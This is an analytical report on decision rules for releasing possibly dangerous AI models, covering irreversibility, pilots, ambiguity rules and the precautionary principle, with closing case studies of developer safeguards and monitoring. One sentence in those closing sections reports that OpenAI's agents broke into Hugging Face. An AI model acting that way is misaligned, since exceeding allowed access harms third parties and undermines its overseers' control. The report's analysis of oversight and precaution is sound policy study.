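In other cases, doing nothing is the irreversible choice. Suppose the foreign model will definitely come out in three months, with a 3% chance of enabling attacks on hospital computers that would do 100 units of damage. The health ministry can protect the computers for 4 units, but only if work starts now. If it must choose now between full protection and none, it should do nothing, because the expected damage is only 3 units. But suppose it can spend 1 unit on preparations now and the other 3 only if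 a perfect test of the new model shows that it is dangerous. The expected loss is then 1 + 0.03 × 3, or 1.09 units, which is less than the expected loss from doing nothing. The chance to learn more is therefore a reason to start now, because a ministry that waited for the test results would be too late to protect the hospitals.

Protective spending can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy, as well as its benefits, may be impossible to recover, and gives the example of fishing fleets, which have few other uses. If the regulator builds a secure laboratory for one type of model and that type proves harmless, it can't get the money back. The economist Charles Kolstad made the same point about pollution controls. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) reports that in Kolstad's model this kind of irreversibility makes early precaution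 the wrong policy.

A delay can also destroy the benefit of publishing. If defenders need the model to find software flaws before criminals do, access a year later may be worthless to them. The delay then loses the full 4 units of benefit, more than the limit of 3.09, so the regulator should publish now even though a perfect test is coming. A regulator should therefore check whether either publishing or waiting could cause permanent losses before calling one of them cautious.

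### When expected learning does not favour more caution

Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that when a choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of more information never makes the irreversible step more attractive. The table shows why. Publishing now loses 3.00 whether or not a test is coming, because the regulator can't act on the result. Better tests can only reduce the loss from waiting.

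Many decisions are about amounts, and then the result can reverse. One of Epstein's examples is a person who must decide how much to spend now and how much to save, before learning what return the savings will earn. Expecting to learn the return gives the person a reason to save more, to take advantage of what they learn. But it also means they will invest better later, so they can afford to spend more today. In Epstein's model, which effect is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. When it is above 1, the second effect is stronger and the person saves less. When it is exactly 1, the information makes no difference.

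Epstein also considers a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers after learning more. If workers can easily replace machines, better information leads the firm to order fewer machines and keep its options open. If they can't, it orders more. In both examples, which way better information changes the decision depends on more than irreversibility.

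Gollier and colleagues studied a case closer to regulation, in which a product may turn out to be toxic and the damage would be proportional to the total amount people have used. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if it had to decide how many laboratories could use a risky biological model each year. It could stop admitting new laboratories, but people would keep the knowledge they had already gained from the model.

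If v measures how good an outcome is, absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′. Prudence, the strength of the motive to save against future risks, is P = −v‴/v″. Expected learning justifies less use now only if P is greater than 2A. In the common case where relative risk aversion is a constant γ, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x, where x is the level of consumption. The condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Gollier and colleagues note that published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so we can't tell from them whether the condition holds.

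In their numerical example, a severe and a mild hazard start out equally likely, and one of two equally likely reports then shifts those odds. The table shows how first-period use changes as the reports become more informative. The most informative reports move the probability of the severe hazard from 50% to either 70% or 30%.

| Relative risk aversion | Use can be undone later | Use cannot be undone |
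|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls from 10 to 4 | Falls from 10 to less than 2 |
| 1 | No change | No change at first, then falls |
| 2 | Rises | Falls over some of the range, rises over some |

When γ is 0.5, irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. When γ is 2, it works against the tendency to use more, and the overall effect depends on the quality of the information. Even P > 2A is enough only for certain preferences or risks, including risks with only two possible outcomes, such as whether a model is harmful or safe.

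*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. It holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, but fails when people are unwilling to shift benefits between periods. Such exceptions don't affect the release of weights in the example, because the regulator must either publish or not. They matter when the regulator decides how many users to admit or how much research to allow, since the hope of learning more next year might then justify a looser limit this year.

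### Pilots

A pilot is a limited trial that lets a company learn before making an irreversible commitment. Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, models a company choosing between deploying an AI system now, running a pilot and waiting. Deployment earns income at once but has a cost the company can't recover, and the installed system benefits from only part of later improvements in AI. Waiting costs nothing but teaches the company nothing about using AI. A pilot costs a little and makes the company better at using whatever system it installs later.

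A pilot is at least as good as waiting when it costs no more than it is expected to add to the value of the later decision. In one of Tewari's invented examples, AI is likely to improve a lot, but the installed system would capture only 20% of the improvement. The pilot is then worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If the system would capture 80%, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Faster progress can therefore make AI more valuable to a company and still give the company a reason to postpone full deployment.

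Tewari assumes that the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. The regulator, by contrast, needs a pilot to find out whether the model is dangerous. Suppose that for a year the developer offers the model to vetted users through an online service that it can switch off. Supervision costs 0.3 units. The loss from delay is now only 0.5 units if the model is safe, because some people can use it, but a harmful model does 5 units of damage before the developer shuts down the service. Evidence from real use catches 95% of harmful models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

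The expected loss from this pilot is 1.23, compared with 1.86 for keeping the model off the market and using the realistic test. The pilot would be worth running even if supervision cost up to 0.9 units. If its evidence were no better than the realistic test's, its expected loss would be 1.83, so most of its advantage comes from better evidence. The regulator should therefore decide beforehand what it needs to observe and choose users who are likely to reveal it.

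### When better information makes collapse more likely

Everything so far assumes that whoever receives information can use it or ignore it. Epstein calls one source of information better than another only if no user would do worse with it. But a source that is better in this sense can still leave its user worse off when other people see the information and react. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) models an institution that can fail permanently, such as a bank or a government that can default. People can't observe its true condition, and if their confidence falls below some threshold, they suddenly act in a way that may destroy it.

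Suppose lenders think a bank has a 60% chance of being sound, and will withdraw their money if their estimate falls below 50%. With no further news, the bank survives. Suppose an inspector then publishes a report that is right 80% of the time. There is a 44% chance that the report is unfavorable, which would lower the lenders' estimate to 27% and cause the bank to collapse. In more than a quarter of these collapses, the bank was sound. Kirk concludes that institutions in this position need some opacity to survive, meaning public information that is less precise but not false.

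The argument holds only if failure is permanent, people change their behaviour abruptly at a threshold, the same public information guides everyone, and confidence starts on the safe side of the threshold. If the lenders began with only 40% confidence and received no report, they would withdraw and the bank would certainly fail. With the report, it would have a 44% chance of surviving. Kirk's general theorem, that the clearest information always gives the lowest chance of survival, is therefore too broad. Kirk's main worked example also contains a mistake. According to the paper, the chance that a sound institution fails approaches 1 as information becomes perfect, but the paper's own formula gives 0. Several of the proofs are only sketches.

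The simpler point still holds despite these problems, and it could affect how the regulator runs a test. Suppose the law lets a developer publish freely until the regulator issues an order. If early results leak and look bad, the developer may publish at once to avoid a refusal, and the test will have caused the irreversible step it was meant to inform. To prevent this, the regulator can obtain a binding promise not to publish from the developer before testing starts, keep the interim results confidential, and release the full results with its decision.

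### Staged release, expiry dates and reversible defaults

In a staged release, the developer takes the steps it can reverse before those it can't. A model might go first to a few outside testers, then to vetted users of an online service, then to the public through the same service, and only then have its weights published. The developer should use each stage to learn something that matters for the next one. If the main worry is what people could do after removing the safeguards, a year of ordinary use with the safeguards in place won't show that. To find out, the developer would need to give a few supervised testers a version without them.

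Tewari recommends deciding what observable result would turn a pilot into full deployment and what result would end it. The regulator should put both conditions in writing before the first stage begins. Otherwise the developer can describe any period without incidents as proof of safety, and a nervous official can keep asking for one more stage. Another stage is worth adding only if it reduces the expected loss from the final decision by more than it costs.

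Orders to withhold a model need expiry dates because a temporary delay can become permanent without any new evidence. Each year of waiting loses 1 of the 4 units of benefit that a safe model would have provided, while the possible harm stays at 100. The action threshold therefore falls from 3.85% at the start to 2.9% after one year, 2.0% after two and 1.0% after three. If the forecast is still 3% after a year, the regulator will withhold the model for good, although it would have published it at the start if it had known that it would learn nothing by waiting. The order should expire soon after the test results are due, and an extension should require a named piece of evidence that could still change the decision.

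An order that expires should not automatically release the weights, because an irreversible step would then happen through inaction. A better default is the widest form of access that the developer can still withdraw, such as a supervised online service, which gives the public some of the benefit while the regulator finishes its work. For the hospital computers, the corresponding default is to begin the preparations, since the ministry can stop them later but would be too late if it waited for the test results.

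## Choosing a rule when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Testing may leave the regulator with a range instead of a single probability, a situation economists call ambiguity. Suppose testing shows only that when the AI forecaster gives 3%, serious harm follows somewhere between 1% and 6% of the time. The action threshold of 3.85% lies inside that range, so the regulator can't tell which action has the lower expected loss.

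In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that shows how people react to ambiguity. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the other urn explains this, because if red has less than a 50% chance, black must have more.

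A regulator does not need a new rule if it can say how likely each probability in its range is. It can take the average and publish if that is below 3.85%. Only the average matters, because expected loss changes in a straight line as the probability rises. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) makes this point about a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and aggressive treatment. The regulator also needs no new rule if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. If the range is 1% to 3%, for example, publishing has the lower expected loss throughout. The difficulty arises when the range includes the threshold and nobody can defend one average over another.

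### Three rules for a range

Under the worst-case rule, a decision-maker scores each action by its highest expected loss over the range of probabilities, then picks the action with the lowest score. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule a theoretical basis in 1989 by proving that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they judged each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. One condition is uncertainty aversion, meaning that a mixture of two equally attractive bets is at least as good as either. With Ellsberg's unknown urn, tossing a coin to choose the colour to bet on gives exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so a cautious person may prefer the toss. The theorem shows that disliking ambiguity can be consistent, but it doesn't show that a regulator should dislike it. The set of probabilities also comes from the person's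 preferences, so it may be wider or narrower than the evidence supports.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, uses the shortfall from the best available action:

regret of an action at p = its expected loss at p − the lowest expected loss available at p.

The rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most compensation a government might owe for its mistakes.

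The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted mix of the worst and best cases. If α is the weight on the worst case, the score of an action is

α × its highest expected loss + (1 − α) × its lowest expected loss,

and the action with the lower score wins. The table applies all three rules to the release decision, with α at 50%.

| Range and rule | Publish | Withhold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
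| 1% to 6%, worst expected loss | 6.00 | 3.96 | Withhold |
| 1% to 6%, largest regret | 2.24 | 2.96 | Publish |
| 1% to 6%, equal mix | 3.50 | 3.86 | Publish |
| 1% to 10%, worst expected loss | 10.00 | 3.96 | Withhold |
| 1% to 10%, largest regret | 6.40 | 2.96 | Withhold |
| 1% to 10%, equal mix | 5.50 | 3.78 | Withhold |

For the narrower range, publishing has its largest regret at 6%, where it loses 6.00 units and withholding loses 3.76, a difference of 2.24. Withholding has its largest regret at 1%, where it loses 3.96 units and publishing loses 1.00, a difference of 2.96.

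The rules give different answers because the worst-case rule compares the loss from publishing at 6% with the loss from withholding at 1%, and the true probability can't be both. Minimax regret compares the actions at the same probability. With two actions, this means checking whether the midpoint of the range is above the threshold, as Dominitz and Manski's analysis of medical treatment shows. The midpoint is 3.5% for the narrower range and 5.5% for the wider one. An equal mix of the best and worst cases also evaluates each action at the midpoint, so it always gives the same answer as minimax regret here. At 1% to 6%, the mix switches to withholding once the worst case gets more than 57.5% of the weight. The weight of 5/8 (62.5%) that Fudenberg and Liang used in their example of a possibly misaligned AI would be enough.

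All three calculations use the same losses and the same range. They differ only in how much possible benefit they would have the regulator give up to avoid a possible harm. The regulator should decide that amount before it sees the range, just as it does with the cost ratios.

### Weaknesses of the rules

The worst-case rule can give up a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss. If the range is 0.1% to 4%, publishing is at most 0.16 units worse than withholding and could be 3.9 units better, but under the rule you still withhold. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, notes that under this rule no innovation is ever approved, however good its trial results, because a trial can never completely rule out that the innovation is worse than what it replaces.

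The rule also depends on the baseline for the losses. With a probability range of 1% to 3.9%, the worst expected loss in the regulator's table is 3.90 for publishing and 3.96 for withholding, so the rule selects publishing. In the version Elkan would prefer, withholding always has a loss of 0 and publishing a safe model counts as a gain of 4. Publishing then has a worst expected loss of 0.06, so the rule selects withholding. The baseline doesn't affect minimax regret, which uses only differences between actions at the same probability.

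Minimax regret has a different problem, which is that adding an option can change the regulator's choice among the others even if the regulator rejects the new one. When the probability of harm ranges from 1% to 10%, the rule favors withholding the weights. Suppose the developer then offers to publish its training code along with the weights. Compared with publishing the weights alone, this adds 6 units of benefit if the model is safe, but raises the loss from 100 to 300 if it is harmful. The largest regret from publishing both is 21 units, so the regulator rejects the offer. But at 1%, publishing both would have been the best action, which raises the largest regret from withholding to 6.90. The largest regret from publishing only the weights is still 6.40, so the rule now favors publishing them alone. Under the worst-case rule or expected loss, adding an option that the regulator rejects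 would not change its choice.

Under minimax regret, the regulator would use a lottery if it could. For the range of 1% to 6%, publishing with a probability of 57% cuts the largest regret to 1.28. Opocher doubts that such lotteries have much practical use, because it is hard to imagine a policymaker deciding at random for a whole population.

Whoever sets the ends of the range has a lot of influence over the decision. If the lower end stays at 1%, the regulator withholds under the worst-case rule once the upper end passes 3.96%, and under minimax regret once it passes 6.69%. One alarmed expert who moves the upper end from 6% to 7% can reverse the decision under minimax regret. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each possibility a weight between 0 and 1, called its degree of membership, according to how seriously the institution takes it, and multiplying each regret by that weight. Unlike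 probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to one. Suppose three forecasters give 1%, 3% and 6%. With full weight on all three, the regulator publishes under minimax regret. If the regulator distrusts the forecaster who gave 1% and halves that weight, the largest weighted regret from withholding falls from 2.96 to 1.48, below the 2.24 for publishing, and the regulator withholds. The same weighting can backfire under the worst-case rule, because giving a possibility more weight can lead the regulator to drop the action that is best if that possibility is true.

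With no information about the probability, the range is 0 to 100%. All three rules then lead to withholding, because a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm. With the same range, the emergency agency with a 75% threshold would keep its reserve fund, because the midpoint of 50% is below the threshold. Whether ignorance favours protection therefore depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

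But complete ignorance is rare. Dominitz and Manski observe that medical statistics usually treat every illness probability from 0 to 100% as possible, although doctors rarely seem to consider all those values equally possible. The regulator can use the record of comparable releases to narrow the range. If it takes the 95% confidence limit as the upper end and 0 as the lower end, it would publish after 38 releases without serious harm under minimax regret, and after about twice as many under the worst-case rule.

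### The precautionary principle

Laws and treaties are more likely to contain a version of the precautionary principle than minimax regret, which they rarely mention. The principle calls for protection against serious harm even when the evidence is incomplete. Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, begins from the complaint that the principle has no agreed definition or criteria for use.

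The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty cannot justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The declaration does not specify how likely the damage must be, and the words "cost-effective" require a comparison of costs. A regulator that uses expected loss complies with the spirit of this version, since it may withhold a model even when the probability of harm is 4%.

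Stronger versions shift the burden of proof. The 1982 World Charter for Nature says that activities should not proceed when people don't fully understand their potential adverse effects. The 1998 Wingspread Statement puts the burden on whoever proposes an activity. Under such a rule, a developer would have to show that its model was safe to publish, and the regulator could refuse without evidence of danger.

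Gardiner defends a narrower principle, based on the philosopher John Rawls's conditions for using a worst-case rule. It applies only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities or have good reason to discount them, when they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic, not merely imagined.

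The release decision meets only some of these conditions. The regulator distrusts the probability, and the harm is realistic if testers have shown how the model could cause it. But hospitals and software companies may care a lot about the 4 units of benefit from a safe model, and a loss of 100 may be bad without being unacceptable. The catastrophe on the regulator's list fits the conditions better, if somebody can explain how this model would contribute to it.

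In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein argues that governments facing a possibly irreversible harm should pay something to keep their options open, which is the idea behind quasi-option value. For catastrophic harms, he argues that they should count the whole expected loss, including a disaster's knock-on effects on the rest of society. If nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks governments may guard against the worst case, as long as doing so doesn't cost too much.

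Some philosophers doubt that these versions share a core. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions, even in the environmental cases he relies on. It argues that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation does better, and that nobody can rank such practices on one scale from weak to strong. If that is right, a regulator can learn very little from a law that requires a "strong precautionary approach", and the law should specify what evidence triggers which action.

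People also disagree about what justifies attention to worst cases. Ambiguity-averse people are cautious because the probabilities are unknown, while risk-avoidant people give bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. The difference would matter if further testing established that the probability of harm was exactly 3%. A regulator concerned only about ambiguity would go back to minimizing expected loss and publish, but a risk-avoidant one might still withhold.

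### The paralysis objection

Sunstein's main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that they forbid every option, including precaution itself. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from side effects, but some people may die for lack of it. If the regulator must stop anything that might cause serious harm, it can't let the developer publish a model that criminals might misuse, but it can't block publication either, because defenders might need the model to find a flaw in hospital software. Sunstein argues that people who think the principle gives clear advice are looking at only some of the risks.

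The objection is strongest against versions of the principle that count any conceivable catastrophe, because almost any action could conceivably lead to one, and so could almost any precaution against it. Gardiner excludes most of these cases by requiring that outcomes be realistic. His other conditions exclude many of the rest, because if withholding could also lead to an unacceptable outcome, the cautious option doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum. The principle then doesn't apply, so it doesn't forbid both actions, but it also doesn't help the regulator choose between them.

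The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that precautions must be proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. Each version of the precautionary principle specifies how much harm must be at stake and how good the evidence must be to justify a precaution. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. The institution adjusts the levels of harm and evidence until the principle recommends some action without ruling out every action. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the institution should prefer those with less harmful side effects.

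Suppose the regulator's version forbids any action that has a known way of causing 100 units of harm. Publishing fails this standard if testers have shown how criminals could use the model to cause that much harm. Withholding passes if its only effect is to lose 4 units of benefit. If defenders can show that hospitals would suffer 100 units of damage without the model, withholding fails too, and the regulator must demand stronger evidence of harm or find another precaution. For efficiency, the regulator should then prefer a supervised online service to a complete ban if the service prevents as much harm.

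Steel's approach answers the objection that precaution must be incoherent. But the institution must still choose the level of harm and the standard of evidence, and more than one combination may meet the approach's requirements. The regulator should therefore set the standard before it knows which models will meet it.

### Unfavourable surprises

Besides being uncertain about the probability of a known harm, the regulator may have overlooked another harm altogether. *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2013) interprets the principle as a rule of thumb for people who may face unfavourable surprises and know that their understanding is incomplete.

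People can have evidence that they have overlooked something without knowing what it is. Grant and Quiggin argue in related work that people can infer this from their own past surprises and from seeing that others are unaware of things. Suppose the regulator reviews 20 past releases and finds five in which the most important effect was one its analysts had not listed. It then has reason to expect more such effects, although it can't describe them. If most surprises are bad and one option is more exposed to them, an analysis of only the known risks will make that option look better than it is.

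Grant and Quiggin would allow an institution to pass over the familiar option for a project that could bring surprises, if a fallback limits the damage. A supervised online service has such a fallback, unlike published weights.

Dominitz and Manski restate the argument mathematically by adding a "none of the above" possibility to the list. They illustrate the need for it with a study that treats the US central bank as weighing three theories of inflation from 1960 onwards. Two of the theories did not exist in 1959, so a real central banker could not have assigned them probabilities then, and the study had to give each an arbitrary starting probability of 1%.

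Dominitz and Manski only set limits on the losses in the extra case, where something unlisted happens, because nobody knows what those losses are. Suppose publishing would be between 20 and 100 units worse than withholding in that case. At a probability of 3%, publishing is 0.88 units better on the known risks. Publishing therefore has the lower expected loss if the weight on the extra case is below 0.88%, because even a 100-unit loss would not cancel that advantage. Withholding has the lower expected loss if the weight is above 4.4%. Between those weights, the answer depends on the unknown loss. If the probability could be anywhere from 1% to 6%, the minimax-regret choice switches from publishing to withholding once the weight passes about 3%.

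The result depends on the assumption that surprises will do more harm to those who publish than to those who withhold. Dominitz and Manski build precaution into these limits, so their calculation can't prove that precaution is right. An open model might also have unforeseen benefits, and withholding it might have unforeseen consequences. The regulator can check part of this assumption by recording good and bad surprises after both kinds of decision. Dominitz and Manski also admit that decision-makers may find it hard to choose a weight for the extra case, and they have not yet studied whether people find such weights useful.

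### Proof of safety and proof of danger

A law that shifts the burden of proof must also specify how much proof is enough. Many regulators use significance tests to set this threshold. With a one-sided 5% test, they assume that a new policy is no better than the existing arrangement, and approve it only if results as good as those observed would occur less than 5% of the time under that assumption. Kaivanto and Kwon objected that this standard stays the same however serious the errors would be.

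*Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) shows how to calculate the relative weights that a significance test implicitly gives to the regret from adopting an inferior policy and the regret from rejecting a better one. The decision-maker can instead choose these weights directly. With equal weights, minimax regret approves a policy whenever its estimated effect is positive, which is equivalent to a test at the 50% significance level. Opocher reports that a test at the 5% level corresponds to weighting the regret from wrongly adopting a policy about 102 times as heavily as the regret from wrongly rejecting one, and a test at the 1% level about 970 times as heavily.

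The factor of 102 is the largest average loss from wrongly rejecting a policy divided by the largest average loss from wrongly adopting one. Suppose the standard error of the estimate, its typical random error, is 1 unit. The worst case for wrongly rejecting a policy is a true benefit of about 1.45 units, which a 5% test misses 58% of the time, for an average loss of 0.84. The worst case for wrongly adopting one is a true harm of about 0.41 units, which the test approves 2% of the time, for an average loss of 0.0082. Tetenov points out that the ratio of only 19 to 1 that textbooks sometimes use to justify the 5% test treats tiny and enormous errors as equally bad.

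These weights apply on top of the measured losses. The regulator's table already treats a miss as 25 times as bad as a false alarm, so a further factor of 102 is a second allowance for caution. If the lower end of the range is 1%, ordinary minimax regret allows the developer to publish when the upper end is below 6.69%. If the regulator multiplies the regret from wrongly publishing by 102, the upper end must be below 3.87%. Demanding proof of safety at the 5% level is therefore almost the same as requiring the whole range to lie below the action threshold.

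Requiring proof of danger reverses the weights. With the upper end at 6%, the regulator could withhold only if the lower end was above 3.82%. It would have to let the developer publish when the range was 1% to 6%, and even when it was 3% to 6%, although most of that range is above the threshold. Under either standard, weak evidence leaves the default in place, so whoever writes the law decides most of the uncertain cases by choosing the default. A legislature that wants to favor one direction by a factor of 102 should explain why.

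Tetenov (2017) offers one possible reason. A company usually knows more about its product than the regulator, and it applies for approval only if the expected profit exceeds the cost of testing. If a product with no benefit has a 5% chance of passing, and approval would bring a profit of $100 million, the company will pay up to $5 million to test it. To deter such applications, the regulator must keep the chance that a product with no benefit passes below the cost of the test divided by the profit from approval. For a typical drug, Tetenov estimates a final trial cost of $119.2 million and a profit of about $802 million, which puts the limit at 14.9%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the limit is 2.7%. These figures are based on averages because he had no data on individual drugs.

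The same reasoning could justify a strict standard for AI developers, but the right level would depend on the money involved. If a safety evaluation costs $1 million and publication is worth $50 million to the developer, an unsafe model should have less than a 2% chance of passing. A cheaper evaluation must be stricter to deter developers equally. Even if developers are unsure whether their own models are dangerous, the same standard, under some further assumptions, deters those whose own beliefs imply that applying would do more harm than good on average. But fully deterring bad applications means rejecting some good ones. Tetenov shows that a regulator with a trusted estimate of how many proposals are bad would set a lower standard of proof.

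A regulator can also ask for more evidence when a policy's benefit is unproven. Epanomeritakis and Viviano apply minimax regret to a choice between approving a policy, rejecting it and paying for another study. The regulator decides immediately if the existing results are strong in either direction, and otherwise pays for the study. How strong the results must be depends on the new study's cost and precision. If more evidence is too expensive, the rule is again to approve any policy with a positive estimated effect.

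### Which rule to use

Expected loss is enough to choose an action when the whole range of probabilities lies on one side of the action threshold, or when the institution can justify using an average for the range. It also works for repeated decisions with bearable losses, such as how many laboratory places to book, because the institution can correct its probabilities as results come in.

When the range includes the threshold, the regulator should look for a third option before debating which rule to use. Waiting a year for the realistic test has an expected loss of 1.49 if the probability of harm is 1% and 2.42 if it is 6%. Its largest regret is 0.49, and it ranks above both publishing now and withholding for good under all three rules. The choice of rule matters only if the regulator can't wait or would learn nothing from the test.

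If the regulator must choose at once, minimax regret is the easiest rule to justify when both errors are serious but survivable and the regulator can defend both ends of the probability range. The release decision meets these conditions at 1% to 6%, so the regulator would publish. It should compare only options it would seriously consider, because including others can change the result. A weighted mix is harder to defend for a single decision because the evidence does not determine the weight. It is more useful to an institution that makes many such decisions and can announce one weight in advance.

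The worst-case rule is better justified under conditions like Gardiner's, when a realistic outcome is unacceptable and the precaution sacrifices little that anyone needs. If testers found that the model could supply the step a dangerous group lacks, the catastrophe would be realistic enough to meet the first condition. To check the second, the regulator would have to find out how much defenders would lose if it withheld the weights.

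The argument from surprises is strongest for a new kind of model whose release nobody could reverse, especially if earlier releases had important effects that analysts missed. It is weaker for a model much like dozens already in use, because the regulator can rely more on what happened after those were released.

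## How developers and governments act on forecasts of AI capability and risk

The regulator in the example has a probability, a table of losses and a threshold, but people making real decisions about advanced AI models rarely have all three. Developers have made many of these decisions under their own safety frameworks, which define levels of dangerous capability and list the safeguards that a model at each level needs. In the four cases below, the developer added safeguards before it had proof that the model had reached the level that required them, and gave no probability of harm. Readers have to infer its decision rule from the evidence it had, the burden the safeguards imposed and whether it could later remove them.

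### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic designed them for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out. The model had clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, under its ordinary protections.

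Under ASL-3, other language models screen users' requests and Opus 4's answers, and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Anthropic also uses more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave its secure computers. Anthropic expected the screening to need a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some harmless requests. It could remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Even then, using them would have had some benefit, because the company wanted practice with the safeguards before a model that needed them arrived.

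Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. The test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models on a virology troubleshooting test. Seven experts who tried it found that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills, and that its mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

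OpenAI's main reason for caution was that its earlier models had already come close to the level. Small improvements can add up to a large one, so a developer that compared each model only with the one before might never see a reason to act. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. These safeguards may obstruct biologists with legitimate questions, but OpenAI can loosen them. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the decision as a good precaution. *ChatGPT Agent*, a more critical review, objects that outsiders have no real way to check a claim by OpenAI that it has met its own security standard.

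In February 2026 OpenAI treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, and this time it published a more explicit rule. It had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm, found that each required three skills, and chose a test for each skill. The skills were finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a High model should pass all three tests, but passing them doesn't prove that a model is High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High.

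Some of the evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex was thin. The model succeeded in 90% of attempts on the consistency test, compared with 87% for its predecessor, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent for a High rating. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. The improvement was larger on simulated network attacks, where the new model solved 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor solved 8. But GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a different set run by the security company Irregular.

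OpenAI responded by monitoring users more closely, sending some risky requests to a less capable model, and requiring frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. These steps inconvenience people who defend computer systems, but OpenAI can reverse them. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the model as the company's first to hit "high" for cybersecurity. His claim is stronger than the system card's, and people who heard only his version could think OpenAI had found that the model reached "high", when it had applied the rating as a precaution.

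The most expensive precaution was a pause in some internal work on Astra, a model that OpenAI was still developing. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out the next level, Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a High model before release, but for a Critical model it requires them during development too. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company therefore paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

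OpenAI also extended its monitoring of the model. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. The company had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. In one test based on recently disclosed flaws, the model found and exploited two previously unknown ones. In another, it built a complete attack on a hardened web browser. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warns users that the new safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. It can relax these safeguards later. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, but it can't recover the weeks lost to the pause.

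### The rule these decisions imply

In all four cases, the developer added safeguards because it could not rule out the capability. This amounts to requiring proof of safety before leaving safeguards off. A worst-case rule could lead to this choice, but so could minimising expected loss when safeguards have only small downsides.

Suppose a developer offers a model through an online service. There is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, a 5% chance that somebody will use it to do 100 units of damage, so the probability of harm is 1%. Safeguards cost 0.5 units whether or not they are needed, and would avert 80 of the 100 units. They are worth adding if the probability of harm is above 0.5/80, or about 0.6%, so the developer should add them even though the model probably lacks the capability. If withholding the model had the costs in the regulator's table,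 the threshold for withholding it would be 3.85%, and the developer should not withhold it.

Classifying a model as High can therefore be the right decision about safeguards even if the model is probably not High. The classification also doesn't show how likely harm would have to be before the developer refused to release a model, because the developer still planned a release in all four cases.

Reversibility strengthens the case for safeguards. A developer can remove a filter at any time, but it can't recover stolen weights or take back instructions its model has given to a criminal.

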